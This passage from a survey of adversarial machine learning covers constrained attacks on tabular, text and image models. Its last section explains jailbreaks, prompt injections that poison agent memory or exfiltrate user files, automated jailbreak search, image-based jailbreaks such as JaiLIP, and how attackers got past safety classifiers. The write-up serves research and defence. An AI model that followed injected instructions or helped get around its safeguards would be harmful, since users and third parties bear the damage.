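Running an unconstrained attack and discarding the invalid results can lead to the opposite mistake. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of handling the rules, using CAPGD without its constraints as the basic attack. One test used a neural network that predicts defaults on loans from the US lender Lending Club. Without an attack, the network had a PR-AUC of 0.308. PR-AUC is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks the rare bad cases above the good ones. The counts in the table are averages over three runs.

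| Treatment of the rules | Valid records with a changed answer | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3.7 | 0.105 |
| Invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Instalment recalculated at every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Same, with features outside the borrower's control frozen | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

Thousands of valid attacks existed, but the unconstrained attack missed nearly all of them because it did not search among valid records. The network therefore looked almost unaffected once the invalid records were discarded. Freezing features did not weaken the constrained attack, which changed about 2,830 answers either way. With the features frozen, all of the altered records were valid.

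On a dataset of online card payments, freezing features had the opposite effect. Repairing the categories at each step raised the number of valid attacks from none to 93.7, but freezing the features outside the attacker's control cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network relied mostly on features the attacker couldn't change.

How researchers handle the rules can change which model looks most robust. When Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on the payment data, a neural network was the most robust of three models if they ignored the rules, but the least robust if they discarded the invalid records afterwards.

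Silva and colleagues had a similar result with their overall robustness score, which gives impossible records very little weight. Their detector seemed robust against unconstrained attacks, scoring 73 out of 100 in the worst case, but it scored 13 against attacks adapted to tables.

### Replacing words in a text

Attacks on text classifiers face similar rules. A name or a product number may have to stay the same, every replacement must be a real word that fits the grammar, and the text must keep its meaning. TextFooler, a widely used attack that Di Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces one word at a time:

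1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls.
2. Start with the word that matters most, and list words with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use a word.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence too different from the original according to a second network.
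4. Choose a replacement that changes the model's answer. If none does, keep the one that lowers its confidence most and move on to the next word.

These checks can pass a bad replacement. Changing "an amazing film" to "an great film" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. Changing "the acting is superb" to "the acting is adequate" turns strong praise into faint praise, so a classifier that no longer labels the review positive may be correct.

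In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), John Morris and colleagues examined the output of TextFooler and another synonym attack. Many of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. The researchers asked people which replacements preserved the meaning, then required much greater similarity and stricter grammar in the attacks' search for replacements. The attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

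This doesn't show that text classifiers are safe, because replacing single words is only one way to reword a text. Spammers and people who send prompts to generative models can write completely new sentences. As with edited photographs, people should check that the original labels still fit the altered texts.

### How much protection the rules give

An attacker may be able to fool a model even when the altered records must follow strict rules. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, attacked network intrusion detectors while keeping the records consistent with the network protocol. For example, if their attack changes a connection's service from TFTP to FTP, it also changes the protocol from UDP to TCP and sets every feature that does not apply to TCP to zero. With full access to the models, the attack made them label more than 95% of the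 attacked records "benign". In one test, it changed only about four features per record on average.

Sheatsley and colleagues then froze randomly chosen features. The success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features. With five, it was still just under 50%, even though the researchers had picked the attacks that the model recognised most clearly.

This success comes partly from a quirk of the data. In NSL-KDD, a collection dating from 1999, most connections that used the chat service IRC were harmless, so the attack repeatedly switched the service to IRC. A real intruder may not be able to carry out the same attack over IRC. The researchers did not test this by sending the altered traffic over a network, so their result applies to feature vectors rather than to working attacks.

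A year later, Sheatsley and other colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. They derived the rules from real records instead of writing them by hand, starting with every possible rule of a certain form and deleting each one that a record broke. If the data contains SSH only with TCP, NTP only with UDP and DNS with both, the remaining rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP.

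Up to 82% of the adversarial examples made with ordinary PGD broke the learned rules. A program then tried to repair these examples by changing up to a fifth of their features, and the researchers counted any it couldn't repair as failed attacks. On a phishing dataset, enforcing the rules this way raised the model's accuracy by up to 34%.

But PGD is poorly suited to such rules because it changes many features at once. The same researchers built an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the program could repair almost all of them. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from the choice of attack.

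### Checking the rules as a defence

A system can reject impossible records before the model classifies them. This check takes little computation, stops careless attacks and catches faulty data. It does not stop an attack such as CAA, which produces records that pass the check.

Some detectors measure the packets and the duration themselves and calculate the rate from them. The three numbers then always agree, whatever traffic an attacker sends, so checking that they agree won't catch the attacker. The check helps only if someone can edit the record directly, for example by filling in a form or tampering with a log.

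Rules learned from data also reject some real records. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, rules learned from the training records rejected 1.7% of the network test records and 0.45% of the phishing ones. On a network with a million connections a day, 1.7% would mean about 17,000 false alarms daily. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest using violations to choose which traffic to inspect more closely, and treating an increase in violations as a sign that normal traffic has changed. Rules that follow from a definition, such as the link between packets, duration and rate, don't reject real records in this way.

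A looser check on the range of each number may be worse than no check. Zeng and colleagues tested a defence that pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back towards it. Against attacks that obeyed the rules and changed only features under the attacker's control, the defence left the loan model's PR-AUC at 0.105 and lowered the payment model's from 0.412 to 0.367. Adversarial training raised the loan model's score to 0.316 and the payment model's to 0.453.

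*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* describes another defence, which adds rules by creating extra yes-or-no features from existing ones. Changing an original feature without updating the extra ones then breaks a rule. An attacker who knows how to calculate the extra features can update them too, so a fair test has to include them in the repair step.

The payment data suggests that relying on features the attacker can't change is a more lasting defence. A tester can estimate how much this would help by running the same constrained attack twice, once changing any feature and once changing only those the attacker controls. If the success rate hardly falls, as with the loans, the model depends too much on features its attackers can change.

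## Testing whether pixel defences stop other attacks

A network trained to withstand small pixel changes may still fail when an attacker recolours a picture or adds fog to it. It may do better than an ordinary network against some larger edits, because those edits alter the same fine detail that pixel attacks exploit. The result depends on the attack, so testers have to measure it for each one.

### Comparing a defended model with an ordinary one

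1. Take two models of the same design, trained on the same pictures. One is ordinary and the other has a defence against small pixel changes.
2. Choose an attack that the developers did not use when they built the defence.
3. Run the attack separately on each model. Pictures made to fool the ordinary model may fail on the defended one simply because the two models differ.
4. Repeat the attack at several strengths, from barely visible changes up to the point where people start to misread the pictures.
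5. Compare the two models' accuracy at each strength, as well as their clean accuracy.

Suppose a recolouring attack cuts the ordinary model's accuracy from 95% to 40% and the defended model's from 87% to 42%. The defended model loses 45 points instead of 55, mostly because it started eight points lower. Under attack, it is only two points more accurate than the ordinary model.

Testing an attack at only one strength can also mislead. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) warped pictures to attack a network trained on ℓ2 pixel changes. The network seemed to resist small warps, but larger ones showed that its robustness to pixel changes did not carry over to warping.

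### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-UA from six attacks that developers are not supposed to use in training. One attack warps the picture, another alters the frequencies that a JPEG file stores, and three cover parts of the picture with fog, snow or a rippled pattern called Gabor noise. The last changes pixels within a limit set by the ℓ1 norm. Each attack uses gradients to find the most damaging version, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Light snow chosen this way fooled networks more effectively than heavy random snow.

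For each attack, a model gets the score

100 × Σaₖ / Σbₖ

where aₖ is its accuracy at strength k, for six strengths. The comparison value bₖ is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached by training a network on that same attack. If a model's six accuracies under fog add up to 180 and the best ones add up to 450, its score is 40. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one trained specifically for the attack.

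They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column of the table shows the average score for the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Score, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
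| ℓ∞ changes up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Best ℓ2 training | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but their results are more encouraging than that. Training on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 tripled the average score against these attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Beyond 8/255, however, the network became less robust to the unforeseen attacks. A team that tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen 16/255 and missed this loss.

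Training on ℓ2 changes gave better protection against other attacks. It clearly helped against all of them except fog, but with a score of 50.7, the network was still far behind specialised ones.

Some of the improvement is possible without adversarial examples. AugMix, a training method that mixes random alterations of each picture, raised another ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. AugMix is a good first step for a team that can't run adversarial training or accept the resulting loss of clean accuracy.

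### Changes to shape and changes to texture

Pixel training can make a network more robust to one semantic change and less robust to another. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues showed this in *Investigating Distributional Robustness* (2020) using BigGAN, which generates images through a series of layers. Altering the early layers changes the setting and the shapes of objects, while altering the late layers changes texture and other fine detail.

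For each generated picture, the researchers looked for the smallest alteration that made a classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label. A person who did not know the study's purpose checked the altered pictures, and the researchers excluded any that no longer showed their original class. The table gives the average size of the alteration, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Numbers can be compared only within a column.

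| Classifier | All layers | First six layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 changes | 36 | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ changes | 35 | 29 | 102 |
| Ordinary EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 24 |

Pixel training made ResNet-50 14 to 19 times as robust to changes in texture, but changes to shape and setting could then fool it at little more than a third of the size previously needed. Dunn and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network relies mostly on texture. Pixel training makes it rely on larger features instead, but some of those are also unreliable, such as a background that often appears with a certain object.

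They call pixel training "counterproductive", but this is true only of the early layers. An attacker free to change every layer needed an alteration more than eight times as large to fool the pixel-trained networks. EfficientNet-B4, a more accurate network with no adversarial training, did equally well in that test and much better against changes of shape. The attack still fooled every network on more than 80% of the pictures.

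### Combining colour changes with a rotation

Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations*, applied several edits to each CIFAR-10 picture in turn. The attack could shift the hue by any amount, rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees, and adjust saturation, contrast and brightness within limits. It used gradients to set the size of each edit and searched for the most damaging order. A second version added pixel noise of up to 8/255.

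| Network and training | Clean | Five semantic edits | Same edits plus pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.2% | 47.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ changes | 87.0% | 25.1% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50, perceptual distance | 82.4% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
| WideResNet-34, ordinary | 94.0% | 34.2% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34, ℓ∞ changes (TRADES) | 84.9% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| WideResNet-34, combined edits | 84.7% | 64.0% | 45.5% |

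For both designs, pixel training cut accuracy under the five semantic edits by almost 23 points. Clean accuracy fell much less, so the pixel-trained networks were more sensitive to these edits. Adding pixel noise to the edits reversed the ranking, because the noise defeated the ordinary networks almost completely. A tester who ran only this combined attack would have wrongly concluded that pixel training protects against semantic edits.

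### Filters that clean the camera picture

Blurring or compressing a picture can remove fine adversarial noise but not a shadow, which covers too many pixels. The MIRAGE attack by Wang and colleagues searches for realistic shadows and wet patches that cause a driving network to map roads incorrectly. They tested it and an ordinary PGD attack on 100 scenes, with three filters that clean the camera pictures before the network processes them. The table gives the average number of road boundaries the network detected per scene.

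| | PGD | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.14 | 8.14 |
| Attack without a filter | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| With JPEG compression | 5.45 | 4.35 |
| With a median filter | 7.01 | 5.12 |
| With DiffPure | 6.99 | 4.97 |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. Because this usually removes a single altered pixel, the filter restored 80.7% of the detections lost to PGD, but it restored only 35.7% of those lost to MIRAGE.

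The difference may be smaller against a better pixel attack, because neither attack took the filters into account, and adaptive pixel attacks are far more effective against purifiers such as DiffPure. The study also did not test any adversarially trained mapping network, so its results apply only to filters.

DiffPure did work against another use of MIRAGE. When the attack aimed to create false road boundaries, it added an average of 1.88 per scene, and DiffPure removed about 78% of them. JPEG compression removed almost none.

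The researchers also copied the main shapes of two MIRAGE patterns in chalk on a closed road. In one case, the network stopped detecting a divider it had detected before. The test covered only one stretch of road, but it shows that even a rough copy can cause the failure outside a simulation.

### Semantic edits that contain hidden pixel noise

An attack that visibly edits a picture may still depend heavily on faint noise. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found this to be true of DiffPrivate, which uses a diffusion model to edit faces so that a recognition network no longer identifies the person. They compared it with their own attack, BoundStyle, which changes features such as age, pose and lighting by editing the latent code of the image generator StyleGAN3.

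Training on pixel changes raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed it by only about one point, up or down, against BoundStyle. DiffPure raised robust accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate and lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. If the study had used only DiffPrivate, pixel defences would have seemed to work against semantic edits of faces.

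A tester can check for hidden noise by compressing the attacked pictures as JPEG files and classifying them again. If most of the attacks then fail, they probably relied on fine pixel detail. The tester should also try an attack that still works after compression before deciding that a pixel defence is enough.

### Cheap examples for text and malware

For records and programs, the equivalent question is whether training on invalid examples protects against valid attacks. Invalid examples take much less computation to make, because they don't have to be working malware or sentences that keep their meaning. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this on text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware classifiers. Training on invalid examples protected models against valid attacks only under specific conditions.

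A developer therefore can't assume that training on adversarial examples that take little compute to make will protect a particular detector against realistic attacks. The developer can test this by training a copy of the detector on those examples, then attacking both that copy and an undefended one with a few hundred realistic examples. This takes far less compute than generating realistic examples throughout training, and it shows whether training on them is necessary.

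### Training on a wider range of changes

Kang and colleagues tried training networks on two kinds of attack at once. They attacked each training picture with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. This took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training alone, but raised the best average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. When they combined ℓ∞ changes with warps, the network never became as robust to warps as one trained on moderate warps alone.

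Tsai and colleagues had more success training on combined edits. Their method attacks each training picture with several edits in sequence, and starts from a network that already resists ℓ∞ changes. In the table above, it raised WideResNet-34's accuracy under the five semantic edits from 11.5% to 64.0%, with almost the same clean accuracy as TRADES. But the test used the same kinds of edit as the training, so it doesn't show how accurate the network would be on pictures with fog or an edited background.

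Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training in 2020 to avoid needing a list of attacks. It replaces the pixel norm with a distance that compares how two pictures activate the layers of a neural network. A slight warp can then count as a small change even if it alters many pixel values. In the tests by Tsai and colleagues, the best perceptually trained network did slightly worse than the one trained on ℓ∞ changes. The comparison may be unfair, because an attack that can shift hue by any amount could push a picture far outside the perceptual limit used in training.

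StyleAT, the defence by Shapira and colleagues, trains face recognition networks on faces edited with BoundStyle. To save time, it runs the attack for 3 steps instead of the usual 30. It also adds pixel noise to the edited faces to protect against attacks such as DiffPrivate. The table gives the share of photograph pairs from two collections that a ResNet still recognised as the same person.

| Attack | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
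|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BoundStyle, medium | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, strongest | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, medium | 71.8% | 86.6% | 30.3% | 41.9% |
| DiffPrivate, strongest | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

The results at medium settings are more informative, because people also found the faces much harder to recognise at the strongest settings. StyleAT did not lower clean accuracy, which is unusual for adversarial training. It also helped against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training, but some of that gain may come from the pixel noise rather than the edited faces. The evaluation used only 372 pairs of photographs, and the improvement on VGG-Face was modest.

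### Undoing blur, patches and warps

Ordinary purification searches for a natural picture close to the one it receives, which makes little sense if the attacker has warped every part of the picture. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, instead try to work out both the original picture and what the attacker did to it. Given an attacked picture x′, they search for a picture x and settings a that minimise

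D(x) + λ₁ · φ(a) + λ₂ · ‖x′ − T(x, a)‖²

T is the type of change, such as a warp, and a describes how far each pixel moves. D(x) comes from a diffusion model and is low when x looks like a natural picture. The function φ penalises large changes, and the last term requires that applying the change to x gives back the attacked picture. The search takes 500 steps per picture, and then an ordinary classifier labels x.

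The next table gives robust accuracy on small pictures of traffic signs. Each adversarially trained network had trained on the type of change that the attack used.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Warp | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% |
| DiffPure | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% |
| NAPPure, knowing the type | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% |
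| NAPPure, not knowing the type | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% |

DiffPure helped against both patches and warps, although it wasn't designed for either. It helped even more on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under blur from 9.6% to 59.4%. NAPPure has a large advantage when the type of change is specified in advance, but that information wouldn't be available in practice. Without it, NAPPure's average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.7%, only slightly better than DiffPure's 57.8%. Each attack in that test still used one of the four types of change that NAPPure can reverse.

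These figures are probably too high. The same study reports 79.1% robust accuracy for DiffPure against pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is higher than the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench. Purifiers often seem this robust until someone averages the attack's gradients over several random runs. The ranking of the defences is more informative than the percentages, although a better attack could change the ranking too.

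### Certificates for colour and rotation

Randomised smoothing can also give a guarantee for some semantic changes. To guard against changes of hue, a classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with a random shift of hue instead of random pixel noise. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 30 degrees and at least 90% of all copies would get the label "frog", the answer stays "frog" for any shift of up to 30 × 1.28, or about 38 degrees. The reasoning is the same as for pixels because shifts of hue add up, so an attacker who shifts the hue by 20 degrees only moves the centre of the random shifts by 20 degrees.

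Rotations don't add up as neatly, because a program that turns a picture computes new pixels by averaging old ones and may cut off the corners. Two turns of 10 degrees therefore give a slightly different picture from one turn of 20, and a proof has to allow for the difference. Another approach, by Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues, rewrites semantic changes as changes inside a norm ball, so that methods for proving robustness to pixel changes can handle them.

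A certificate covers only the type of change it describes. The 38-degree guarantee does not cover a picture of a frog that is both recoloured and rotated. Edits such as ageing a face have no simple formula on which to base a certificate. Shapira and colleagues suggest smoothing a generator's latent code as future work. Even if that worked, the guarantee would cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

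### Why these defences are behind

Researchers have no agreed set of semantic changes to defend against. RobustBench can rank hundreds of models because it tests them all against the same norm ball, while the studies above used different attacks, limits and datasets. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues proposed a contest, Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, that would have made such a set unnecessary. Defenders would submit models that tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could use any picture that people clearly recognise as one or the other. A single confident mistake would defeat the model. The contest is closer to what real attackers can do, but unlike a norm-ball test it needs people to judge the pictures.

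Keeping an attack inside the permitted set is also harder. Clipping can keep a hue shift or a rotation within its limits, but it can't keep an edited face recognisable. BoundStyle limits the length of the change to the latent code. This length is easy to compute, but people still have to check how long the change can be before the person becomes hard to recognise.

Making the examples can take more computation than the rest of the training. StyleAT went through 52,269 pairs of photographs eight times, which requires about 418,000 edited faces. At the measured speeds, making them on one graphics processor would take about 383 days with DiffPrivate (79 seconds per picture) and about 40 days with the full BoundStyle attack (8.3 seconds). Even with the three-step version, training one network took up to four days on eight processors, plus about nine processor-days to prepare the photographs.

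### Training goals that conflict

More computing power wouldn't remove the conflict between different kinds of robustness. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) explain this conflict through the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels. A pixel change of ℓ2 length ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖, so a network that resists pixel changes needs a small gradient. A network that resists colour changes needs a gradient with no component in the directions those changes move the picture. Both networks still have to respond to the differences between classes.

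Suppose pictures have only two coordinates, colour and shape, and the classes differ in the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The network can tell them apart only if its gradient g satisfies g · u ≥ 1. The shortest such gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with a length of 1, but its colour component of 0.6 means that colour changes can still raise the loss. If the colour component must be zero, the shortest gradient is (0, 1.25), and small pixel changes can raise the loss by 25% more than with the first gradient.

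This argument applies only to very small changes, and only where colour helps to distinguish the classes. It doesn't rule out a network that is fairly robust to both. But some methods for training on several attacks do show a severe trade-off. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 to resist two kinds of pixel attack and five kinds of colour attack. The table compares three existing methods with their own, TaFD. ACE is one of the colour attacks, and the last column averages all seven.

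| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Mean-AT | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD reduces the conflict by using separate parts of the network for different attacks. Pixel attacks mostly add fine detail, while colour attacks change large areas in the same way, so the two leave different patterns in a picture's spatial frequencies. During training, TaFD groups the attacks by these patterns. A small classifier predicts the group for each new picture and sends it through layers trained for that group. Training took about 80 minutes with six groups and 49 with one.

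An attacker could try to send a picture to the wrong layers, so Xie and colleagues tested an attack that aimed to fool both the small classifier and the main network. It often changed the predicted group but did not lower the robust accuracy any further. They suggest that a pixel attack has to look more like a colour attack to get into the wrong group, which makes it weaker.

TaFD still scored only 13.6% under the ℓ∞ pixel attack, about half the score of a network trained only on that attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the ResNet-34 version averaged 12.2%, behind MNG at 14.1% and Mean-AT at 13.5%. The colour attacks used the same settings in training and testing, so these results don't show whether TaFD would resist a stronger colour attack or a new one.

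## Attacks that make generative models produce harmful output

In the attacks described so far, the altered input still has a correct answer. The model should label a recoloured frog as a frog and a disguised intrusion as an intrusion. Most requests to a generative model, which writes text or makes pictures, have no single correct answer. Its developers instead forbid certain outputs, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon, whatever the input.

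If an output is always forbidden, any input that produces it can count as an attack, including a completely new text of several thousand words. The attacker therefore no longer has to stay close to an original. By contrast, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would not be an interesting attack on an image classifier, as Rando and colleagues point out, because the correct answer changes too. Some successful attacks on generative models are trivial, such as pasting in harmful text and getting the model to repeat it, which gains the attacker nothing.

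Text is also harder to search than pictures. Language models read it as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A pixel attack can raise a value from 0.50 to 0.53, but no token is partway between two others. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, so it is often wrong about the effect of swapping a whole token. A list of 100,000 tokens also allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of only 20 tokens, too many to try them all.

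The goal is vaguer as well. A language model writes a reply y one token at a time, and the probability of the whole reply to an input x is

P(y | x) = Π P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

An attack can use gradients to make one particular reply more likely, but harmful replies can take many forms. Researchers have therefore often aimed for a reply that begins by agreeing to the request. The rest of the reply may still be useless, so getting this opening doesn't prove that the attack worked.

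### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce forbidden output. The attacker is the user, and the harm usually falls on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack planned with the model's help.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or the description of a tool. If the model follows them, the victim is often its user. For example, the model may send the user's private files to the attacker.

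Agents are especially exposed because they can use tools such as browsers and payment services. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers on attacking and defending them. A document an agent finds in a web search can corrupt its long-term memory and change what it does weeks later in an unrelated task. In one study, attackers who could only send queries planted false entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. These entries do harm only if the agent later acts on them. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that unfold over several sessions, so a good score is no evidence that an agent is safe from such attacks.

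Testers can often tell more easily whether a prompt injection succeeded than whether a jailbreak did, because they can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email. But they need a realistic environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build.

### How attackers search for an input

Gradient-guided token search requires the model's weights. A program uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries them and keeps those that bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. According to Rando and colleagues, the search is often close to random and typically produces gibberish.

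Other programs search among readable texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed list genetic algorithms, which refine fluent jailbreaks over many rounds, and attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The second model bases its changes on the target's replies, so the attacker doesn't need the target's weights.

With reinforcement learning, the attacker trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it whenever the target produces forbidden output. Training takes many attempts, but the trained model can then write new attacks quickly. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) mentions one such system, Arondight, which combines text and pictures. Text attacks can transfer between models, as pixel attacks do. CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers jailbreaks from small open models that worked unchanged on leading commercial systems.

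People can also get a model to produce harmful output through role play, social engineering or a long conversation that approaches the forbidden subject gradually. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. Schwinn and colleagues cite work that combined human-written attacks with automated search and succeeded almost every time.

Automated attacks have improved since then. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, introduced an automated method that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can no longer assume that jailbreaking such a system takes a skilled person.

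### Altered pictures as a way in

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, which gives the attacker pixels to change and makes gradients useful again. Mia and Amini, of Florida International University, adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack for this purpose. Their attack, JaiLIP, looks for a picture x′ that minimises

(1/n) Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² + c · L(x′, T)

The first term is the average squared change to the n pixel values. L is low when the model is likely to answer the picture with one of the 66 derogatory sentences in the set T. The constant c again sets the balance. JaiLIP is a pixel-level attack like the original, but its goal is harmful text instead of a wrong class.

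They combined the altered picture with prompts from a standard test for toxic language and measured how many replies an automated tool flagged. The table compares JaiLIP with PGD on BLIP-2, a research model, and gives each picture's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original.

| Picture | Replies flagged | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 33.7% | 1 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 62.8% | 0.598 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 64.0% | 0.313 |
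| PGD, 64/255 | 61.5% | 0.131 |
| JaiLIP | 69.2% | 0.474 |

Mia and Amini call JaiLIP's changes imperceptible, but by this measure the changes distorted the picture more than PGD's did at 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Part of JaiLIP's advantage may come from this larger distortion. PGD also did slightly worse at 64/255 than at 16/255, even though the larger limit allows every picture that the smaller one does. Either PGD's search was weak, or making the 66 sentences more likely is an unreliable way to make other replies toxic.

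The difference was greater on MiniGPT-4, another research model. The tool flagged 28.0% of replies with the unaltered picture, 48.5% with PGD at 16/255 and 66.4% with JaiLIP.

In another test, the researchers optimised a picture to produce unsafe answers about transport. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that an altered picture of a traffic light got BLIP-2 to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. Zimmerman also warns that small businesses often use small models that are vulnerable to such pictures.

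The attack needs the model's weights, and BLIP-2 was already poorly protected, since a third of its replies were flagged without any attack. The results therefore apply to open models without further safeguards, and are weak evidence about the best-defended commercial systems. A user who wants forbidden text can upload obvious noise, because no one else has to see the picture. An attacker may need to hide the change when planting a picture for another person's agent to read.

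Some attacks on vision-language models rely on what the picture shows instead of pixel noise. An attacker may show the model a character to imitate, or split a harmful request between the picture and the text. A defence that removes fine noise won't stop these attacks.

### Judging whether a reply is harmful

A program can check whether a classifier answered "frog", but deciding whether a reply would help someone build a weapon takes judgement. Early studies searched replies for certain phrases. Most studies now use another language model to assess replies, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them.

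In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues measured how well this works. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 on compliance with the request, relevance to it, and the share of listed harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two measures and at least 0.5 on the third.

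They then compared the automated verdicts on 600 attempts with human labels and found that the two matched 89.0% of the time. The automated verdicts misclassified 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including 33% in biology.

If those error rates held for every attack, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% (0.9 × 76.4% + 0.1 × 2.3%). Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it works on more than 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemistry, so they would not count this one as universal. A model that resisted 1,000 attacks would appear to fail about 23 times. Testers should therefore have people check a sample of the apparent successes and failures.

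The human labels are also limited because the labellers, though experienced at attacking models, were not chemists or biologists. They judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, not whether it would work.

Rando and colleagues describe further problems with automated judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge as well as the model. A defence can score too well if it filters replies with a model similar to the judge, because both will miss the same harmful replies.

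### What each defence assumes

In refusal training, developers train the model to decline harmful requests, including known jailbreaks. This resembles adversarial training, but there is no norm ball to search, so developers can train only on attacks they have collected or generated. The method relies on new attacks resembling those, and a test of twelve defences by Milad Nasr and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they will.

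Other training methods target the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies harmful output, then train the model to disrupt that pattern. These methods assume that harmful outputs produce similar patterns however the attacker words the request. Rando and colleagues are sceptical, because researchers once detected adversarial images in a similar way until new attacks evaded the detectors.

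Input and output classifiers are separate models that read the request or the reply and can block it. They depend on the harm being recognisable in the text they read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model disguise its reply. These attacks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

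They replaced the input classifier with one that reads each part of the reply together with the request. Because this took more computation, they later added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the protected model's own internal numbers a:

p = σ(w · a + b)

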